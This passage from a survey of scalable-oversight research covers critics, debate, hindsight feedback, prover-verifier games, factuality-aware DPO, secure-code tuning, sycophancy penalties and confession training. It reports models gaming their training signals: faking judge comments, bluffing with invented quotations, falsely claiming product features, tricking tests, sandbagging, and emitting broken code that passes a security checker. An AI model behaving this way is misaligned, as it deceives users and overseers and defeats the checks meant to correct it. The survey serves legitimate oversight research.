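The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

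McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted a false criticism.

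CriticGPT's main weakness was that it reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to contain more false ones. Contractors who started from the critic's draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Their reviews were also much more thorough than those of people working without help.

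Even an unreliable critic could change the direction of training. Suppose, as before, that 60% of raters prefer the sumatriptan answer without the heart warning, but 90% prefer the safer answer once a critique mentions the omission. If the critique mentions it in half of the comparisons, the safer answer wins 65% of the votes. The two answers would tie if the critique mentioned the omission in one comparison in five, although false criticisms of the safer answer would raise that threshold.

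McAleese and colleagues assumed that better-informed votes would produce a better model, but they did not train one to check. They warned that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the votes. Their test programs were short, so the results are weak evidence about faults spread across many files.

Several later critics help a model revise its answer rather than help a human rater evaluate it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trains critics for this purpose. *Critique-RL* (2025) does so in two stages, first teaching the critic to detect errors and then to suggest useful corrections.

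*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether critiques improve a judge's verdicts. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The baseline omitted the critic. The judge's score in the table, from 0 to 100, averages how well it judges right answers and how well it judges wrong ones.

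| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
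| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. With simpler instructions, the first reduction was only 7.3 points. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critique helps only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims.

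Critiques therefore help raters who lack time or knowledge. They can't reveal a tool log that the critic hasn't seen either, and a critique of one answer can't show whether the model's confidence is calibrated.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

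In the best-known tests, which used QuALITY, only the debaters could read the passage. Other judges questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser. An opposing debater has a reason to quote evidence that a single adviser obscures. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors that judges made with a human adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

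Debate thus helps raters when they are not shown the relevant material, but it less clearly helps them judge material they already have. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding quotations. They also note that forcing an adviser to defend wrong answers can make the single-adviser baseline artificially weak. In their experiments, where the judge could see the whole problem, rebuttals added no benefit beyond that of a single critique.

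*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who lacked knowledge of the subject. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on technologies such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

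Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. However, the debate group started ten points lower, and the final scores are only nine points apart, a gap that could be due to chance with about 100 people per experiment. The debate group's 57.6% is also not much better than guessing between two options.

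Developers could get more accurate verdicts from such judges by combining or filtering them. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Weak judges may do better if the advisers settle their differences first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers who worked through a disagreement step by step improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% compared with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. If both advisers accept the same error, the judge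 also sees no objection to it, a risk that debate reduces.

### Training against a critic

A better verdict is useful for training only if it stays reliable once a model starts optimizing for it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with difficult mathematics problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned two roles, solver and critic. A weaker judge, kept fixed during training, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

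Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that looked like they came from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

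The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop training. But the runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain part of the stability.

The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. When its critiques had no word limit, they grew longer and won on almost every problem. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

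Two simpler approaches failed. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train along with the solver was no better than no critic, which suggests that training against a fixed tool like CriticGPT may not help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in ordinary preference votes, led to faster reward hacking than showing one.

### Judging after the consequences

Critiques and debates tell a rater more about an answer, but not what happens when someone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, postpone the vote until the rater has seen a simulated outcome. Their main test is an online shop:

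1. A chatbot advises a simulated customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of the three products on sale, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys a product or leaves.
3. A world model, here a language model that simulates what happens next, reveals whether the purchase met the customer's need.
4. The customer compares visits to two shops, and these preferences train the chatbot through RLHF or DPO.

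Ordinary feedback skips the third step. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with and without that step and measured true usefulness separately. They scored it as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
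| Simulated customers: true usefulness | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

(The simulated results are for a Llama 2 chatbot trained with reinforcement learning, and the results for people are for a Llama 3 chatbot trained with DPO.)

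When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while usefulness fell, until customers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. This is a clear silent regression, though the raters in training were simulated. The 200 human participants rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

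Liang and colleagues say the simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. A chatbot can make a rater too optimistic about a product, but it can't influence a world model that never reads the conversation, so it has less to gain from exaggerating. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model, usefulness was still 0.12.

They also prove a bound on what the rater misses by seeing only the first $N$ steps of the consequences. If each step's reward lies between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, and later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, cutting off the rest changes the comparison between two chatbots by at most

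$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only the error from the cutoff, not mistakes in the simulation.

Hindsight also leaves out the options the customer didn't choose. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones at \$770 and \$950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the \$950 one. The customer bought it and was satisfied, because the simulated outcome included nothing about the cheaper machine.

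This design addresses harm that appears only after the vote. It could also help with calibration, since raters would see which confident claims turned out to be wrong, but Liang and colleagues did not test that. Medicine would be harder than shopping. The world model would have to predict that sumatriptan can harm people with heart disease, and if only one simulated patient in 100 had heart disease, the rater would see no reason in the other 99 outcomes to prefer the answer with the warning. Developers could simulate more patients with heart disease, but only if they already suspected the problem.

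### Answers that are easy to check

Another way to help a hurried rater is to train the model to write answers that take less time to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, by repeating two steps:

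1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles through reinforcement learning. The helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it.

The sneaky role gives the verifier increasingly subtle errors to learn from. The helpful role has to write solutions that even a small model can follow.

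Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. They became less accurate on the sneaky ones, but that result comes from a pilot study the researchers consider potentially flawed. Kirchner and colleagues also trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became more accurate than the helpful prover, but contractors found its solutions harder to judge, and late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible.

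The researchers call the accuracy given up for easier checking a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, with about 60% of answers correct after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone. They try to avoid the tax by training one model, the solver, only for correctness and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained on both goals. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to judge, including the 43% that were wrong.

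The game is also sensitive to the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. Solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow when the verifier was as large as the prover.

Checkable answers mainly help raters who lack time. They make a wrong step easier to find, but a clear answer about sumatriptan can still omit the heart warning. The training also needs gold labels, so its value for questions without them depends on whether the model writes checkable answers to those questions too. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this.

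### Assistants with the same blind spots

An assistant may miss the same faults as the model it checks, or persuade the rater of something false. The experiments show both problems, though neither makes assistance useless.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic was the same model that had written the answer, yet it still improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of the answers correctly, but a critic that approved every answer would already be right 60% to 74% of the time. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly approved a wrong answer rather than invented an objection. A critic that shares the answering model's blind spot therefore tends to stay silent or agree, which a rater could easily mistake for confirmation.

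Using different models as judges may help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). With a mixture of models and assigned personalities, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Mixed panels became more accurate through discussion, while panels of copies did not.

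Persuasion is more of a problem when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with a judge that could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. The critic learned to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Even so, the solver became more accurate than it did without a critic. Letting the solver reply improved the results further, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

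The same researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to be both honest and convincing. It learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. A critic can therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge.

Elasky and colleagues recommend two checks before using a critic: whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first check needs gold labels, but only for a sample of answers. Someone who knows about the heart risk would have to label the sumatriptan answer, because a critic and a judge that had both missed the risk would agree with each other.

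## Oversight that adds a second signal beside the rater

Even a well-informed rater usually casts a single vote that has to cover tone, clarity, truth and safety. Developers can use that vote for what raters judge well and separately measure properties they cannot see. This second signal may come from a fact-checker, a program that scans code for flaws, an expert's score or the model's own report.

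### Three ways to combine the signals

One way to use a second signal is to correct the preference labels before training. If a checker finds that raters preferred a false answer to a true one, the developer reverses the label. Another way is to add the checker's weighted score to the reward. A third is to optimize for approval only while the property the checker measures stays at or above its level in the starting model.

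With a weighted sum, a gain in one quality can pay for a loss in another. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to approval and to the share of medical answers that include every necessary warning:

| | Approval | Answers with all warnings | Sum | Meets a 95% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 95% | 165 | Yes |
| Tuned model | 85% | 85% | 170 | No |

Adding the approval and warning scores favors the tuned model, although it omits warnings three times as often as the starting model. Doubling the weight on warnings puts the starting model ahead, 260 to 255, but a third model, tuned to 95% approval with the same 85% on warnings, would then win with 265. The floor on warnings rejects both tuned models. However, it gives no credit for improving on the starting model, so that model's faults can remain.

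Correcting the labels avoids having to choose how much weight to give the second signal, but it does not guarantee that the tuned model will be more accurate. In FLAME's pilot study, training on pairs that correctly favored the more accurate biography still made the model less accurate.

### Correcting votes for false answers

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues correct preference labels with a method they call F-DPO. They started with about 80,000 preference pairs judged by people and models. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and a language model wrote additional false answers. Balancing the mix left 45,000 pairs. The researchers swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels whenever the preferred answer was false and the rejected one was factual. If both were factual or both false,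 they kept the original preference.

They also changed the DPO loss to put more pressure on pairs that differ in factuality:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, $\beta$ is DPO's penalty weight, and $m$ measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is false, and 0 otherwise. In ordinary DPO, the push on a pair fades as $m$ grows. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls from half its maximum at $m=0$ to under 1% at $m=50$. With $\lambda=100$, the value in the main tests, the push is still above 99% of its maximum at $m=50$. This sustained push may worsen calibration, because Huang and colleagues reduced confident errors by capping $m$.

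The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to have noticeable factual errors.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

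Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. That looks like silent regression, but the training pairs included artificial errors and had been rebalanced, so ordinary votes might do less harm. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, though it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training. For Qwen2.5-14B, the error rate was 3.6% with label swapping alone and 3.2% with the margin alone, so both parts contributed.

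GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the models may have partly learned what it labels as true. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.8 on a sample. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, which is a more independent check, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

A true-or-false label does not show whether an answer omits a caveat. If every sentence in both versions of the sumatriptan answer is correct, both count as factual, and F-DPO keeps the raters' preference for the one without the heart warning.

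Expert scores can catch such omissions, and Elhassan and colleagues used them to correct a ranking of medical models. If a clinician chose one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reversed the vote. They then refitted the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule reversed at most about 6% of the votes that had scores.

The order of the models still changed noticeably, and several of the more cautious ones moved up. A few reversals can change the order when models are close. If A beats B in 52 of 100 comparisons and the rule reverses four of A's wins, B leads 52 to 48. But the rule doesn't address ties in safety, which were far more common than contradictions, or errors the clinician missed. The researchers didn't train a model on the corrected votes. The new order is also not a reliable safety ranking, because the models had answered different questions.

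### Security and the cost in working code

A secure program and an insecure one may differ by only a few tokens, as the two versions of the order function do. Ordinary preference tuning compares whole programs, so most of the tokens it compares are irrelevant to security. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces localized preference optimization (LPO), which compares only the tokens that differ.

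The researchers had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs, with explanations of the flaws. Two static analyzers checked the secure versions, and GPT-4o revised them once in response. About 13% of the revised examples still had security issues. The researchers first trained four models to imitate the explanations and secure programs, then applied LPO. Each cell below gives figures for the original model, the model after imitation and the model after LPO, in that order.

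| Model | Programs with a detected security flaw | Coding problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56% → 29% → 21% | 47% → 51% → 51% |
| CodeLlama | 56% → 31% → 16% | 30% → 37% → 37% |
| Mistral | 55% → 27% → 15% | 27% → 37% → 29% |
| StarCoder2 | 56% → 32% → 11% | 33% → 38% → 39% |

All four models finished more secure and better at coding than they began. However, the imitation stage produced most of the coding gain, and LPO then reversed most of Mistral's gain. On a second coding test, LPO lowered the success rate of all four models by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The researchers found that some models added needlessly complex code for security.

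Training also exploited the security signal. LPO normally includes a term that keeps the model imitating the parts of the program unrelated to security. Without this term, StarCoder2's rate of detected flaws fell further, to 8%, but it solved only 27% of the coding problems, fewer than before any training. Hasan and colleagues explain that models trained this way tend to write incoherent or unparsable code, which an analyzer may treat as secure. A developer relying on the analyzer alone would have picked this version.

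Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, added security to the reward in reinforcement learning. A teacher model marks the tokens that implement a safeguard and checks the whole program for vulnerabilities. Token $j$ in a program of $L$ tokens then earns

$$r_j=r_{\text{orig},j}+\alpha\,s_j+\frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}\,v$$

where $r_{\text{orig},j}$ comes from an ordinary reward model. The value of $s_j$ is 1 for a safeguard token, and $v$ is 1 if the program is vulnerable; otherwise they are 0. The penalty $r_{\text{global}}$ is negative and grows with the number and severity of the vulnerabilities.

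This is a weighted sum, so safeguards can offset a vulnerability. If $\alpha$ were 0.05 and the penalty were −1, twenty additional safeguard tokens would cancel the penalty. The models nevertheless became more secure overall. On a C and C++ benchmark that counts only programs that work and resist attack, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model improved from 28.9% to 38.5%. Scores on two general coding tests held steady or rose slightly for all three models tested.

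After supervised training, the Qwen model scored 32.7%. Reinforcement learning with only the ordinary reward lowered the score to 30.8%, while using both the ordinary and token rewards raised it to 38.5%.

Quan and colleagues also retested the 2025 method on the same benchmark, where it lowered the scores of all three models. The Qwen model's score, for example, fell from 28.9% to 23.1%, but it rose from 75.9% to 80.0% on another benchmark that measures only security. The 2025 training data were in Python, so C and C++ were a hard test of how well the method transfers. The first benchmark also seems to be small. Its scores look like fractions of 52 tasks. If so, the Qwen model lost three tasks with the 2025 method and gained five with the newer one.

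### The smallest penalty that sets a floor

With a floor, the developer does not have to guess the right weight. Shapira and colleagues show this for sycophancy, requiring that the tuned model agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. Of all the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the ordinary tuned model in KL divergence. A developer can produce it by running RLHF as usual but subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

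$$\lambda^*=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As in the covariance theorem, a larger $\beta$ means more optimization pressure, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and a penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The two effects cancel when $\lambda$ has the value in the formula. If tuning alone would reduce agreement, the penalty is zero.

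The penalty changes only the balance between answers that agree and answers that correct. Among answers that correct, tuning favors the clearer or better organized ones as much as before, so this is the smallest change that meets the condition.

The right penalty depends on how strongly the developer optimizes. In the earlier example, where a few flawed answers earned very high rewards, mild tuning made the flaw less common but strong tuning made it more common. If the flaw is sycophantic agreement, the necessary penalty is zero at $\beta=0.5$, 0.37 at $\beta=1$ and about 2.0 at $\beta=2$. If a developer set the penalty at 0.37 and then trained at $\beta=2$, the model would agree sycophantically 88% of the time, up from 20% at the start.

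A separate penalty for every question would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that keeps the average agreement rate from rising. But agreement could still rise on medical questions if it fell enough on trivia.

Training with this penalty requires knowing which users hold a false belief and detecting when an answer agrees with it. The detector could be a language model, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, for example in what an answer emphasizes, and that the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Detected agreement would then stay within its limit while real agreement rose.

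They did not test the penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. This result supports penalizing agreement, though it doesn't show whether the smallest penalty preserves more of tuning's benefits than a cruder one.

### Rewarding an honest report

A model may be able to report a fault that no outside checker can find. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report such faults in a "confession" after it answers. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, so a more pleasing answer cannot make up for a dishonest confession.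 This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a shortcut.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that, although the confession's judge can also be fooled, telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, denying the trick might again work half the time, but pointing to the exact line of code that fooled the tests is much more likely to satisfy the judge.

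OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model sometimes wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the judge. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the bad answers, but the model's confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

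OpenAI reports an average false negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, which it describes as the probability that the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. If that is a share of all cases, the share of misbehavior that goes unconfessed is higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, 22% of its misbehavior would go unconfessed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. After misbehaving, the trained model more often stated clearly that it had failed, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit doing so to avoid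 a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

The same researchers gave confessions to a monitor that looks for misbehavior. In many cases it did worse with a confession than with the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Some of the tests checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession might not mention because it reports on broken instructions.

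Confessions fail mostly when the model doesn't realize it has made a mistake. If training for approval has taught a chatbot to drop a heart warning it knows about, it might admit the omission in a confession. If the chatbot never knew the warning was necessary, it would honestly report no problem. The judge would also have difficulty catching a dishonest confession, because the judge would need to know that the warning was necessary.

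Honest reporting can be unstable if training doesn't reward it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to admit failure on arithmetic puzzles, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated this 20 times. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. A developer who compared only the puzzle scores would have thought the models were similar.

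Feng and colleagues then trained models to use a polite phrase unrelated to success or failure. The phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs when nothing in the question determined whether to use it. When the training examples tied it to a marker in the question, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests that explicit training can make a behavior reliable, although the researchers did not test rewards for confessions.

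They reduced the instability by penalizing movement away from the starting model only on failed answers that used the correct format. Like a floor, this penalty protects existing behavior, and it doesn't need an honesty detector. With the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer problems, while the 7-billion-parameter models solved slightly more.

Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could also change those answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the main model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't make the answers better or worse.

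### What a second checker costs and misses

Human fact-checking is too expensive for most training. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) cites an estimate of \$4 to check one long answer. At that price, checking both answers in each of F-DPO's 45,000 pairs would cost \$360,000, and it would cost more if physicians did the checking.

Huang and Chen built an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims, searches Wikipedia for evidence and asks GPT-3.5 whether the evidence supports each claim. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. The checker is partly based on a benchmark for long answers that uses the same approach with Google Search.

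The way developers turn these verdicts into a score creates another target. If the score is the share of claims that are true, a model can do very well by making one safe claim and stopping. The researchers therefore combined this share with a measure of length, which gives full credit only to answers with at least 100 claims:

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad R=\min\left(1,\frac{\text{number of claims}}{100}\right)$$

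Here $P$ is the share of claims that are true. One true claim now scores only 0.02, but the formula can also favor padding. An answer with 50 claims, all true, scores 0.67, while one with 76 true claims and 24 false ones scores 0.86. Answers above 0.75 counted as good and the rest as bad, so training would push the model toward the answer with 24 errors. A separate signal for each sentence partly offsets this by discouraging sentences with unsupported claims.

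Many properties that raters can't see have no practical automated or human check. No program can predict how hard a codebase will be to maintain in five years, or determine whether advice suits a patient who hasn't mentioned a heart condition. A developer can't enforce a minimum standard for a property nobody measures, and controlling one known fault can push training toward another, as in bias substitution.

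Using every available checker as a reward also leaves none for an independent audit. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, coding tests served as such an audit and exposed the broken programs.
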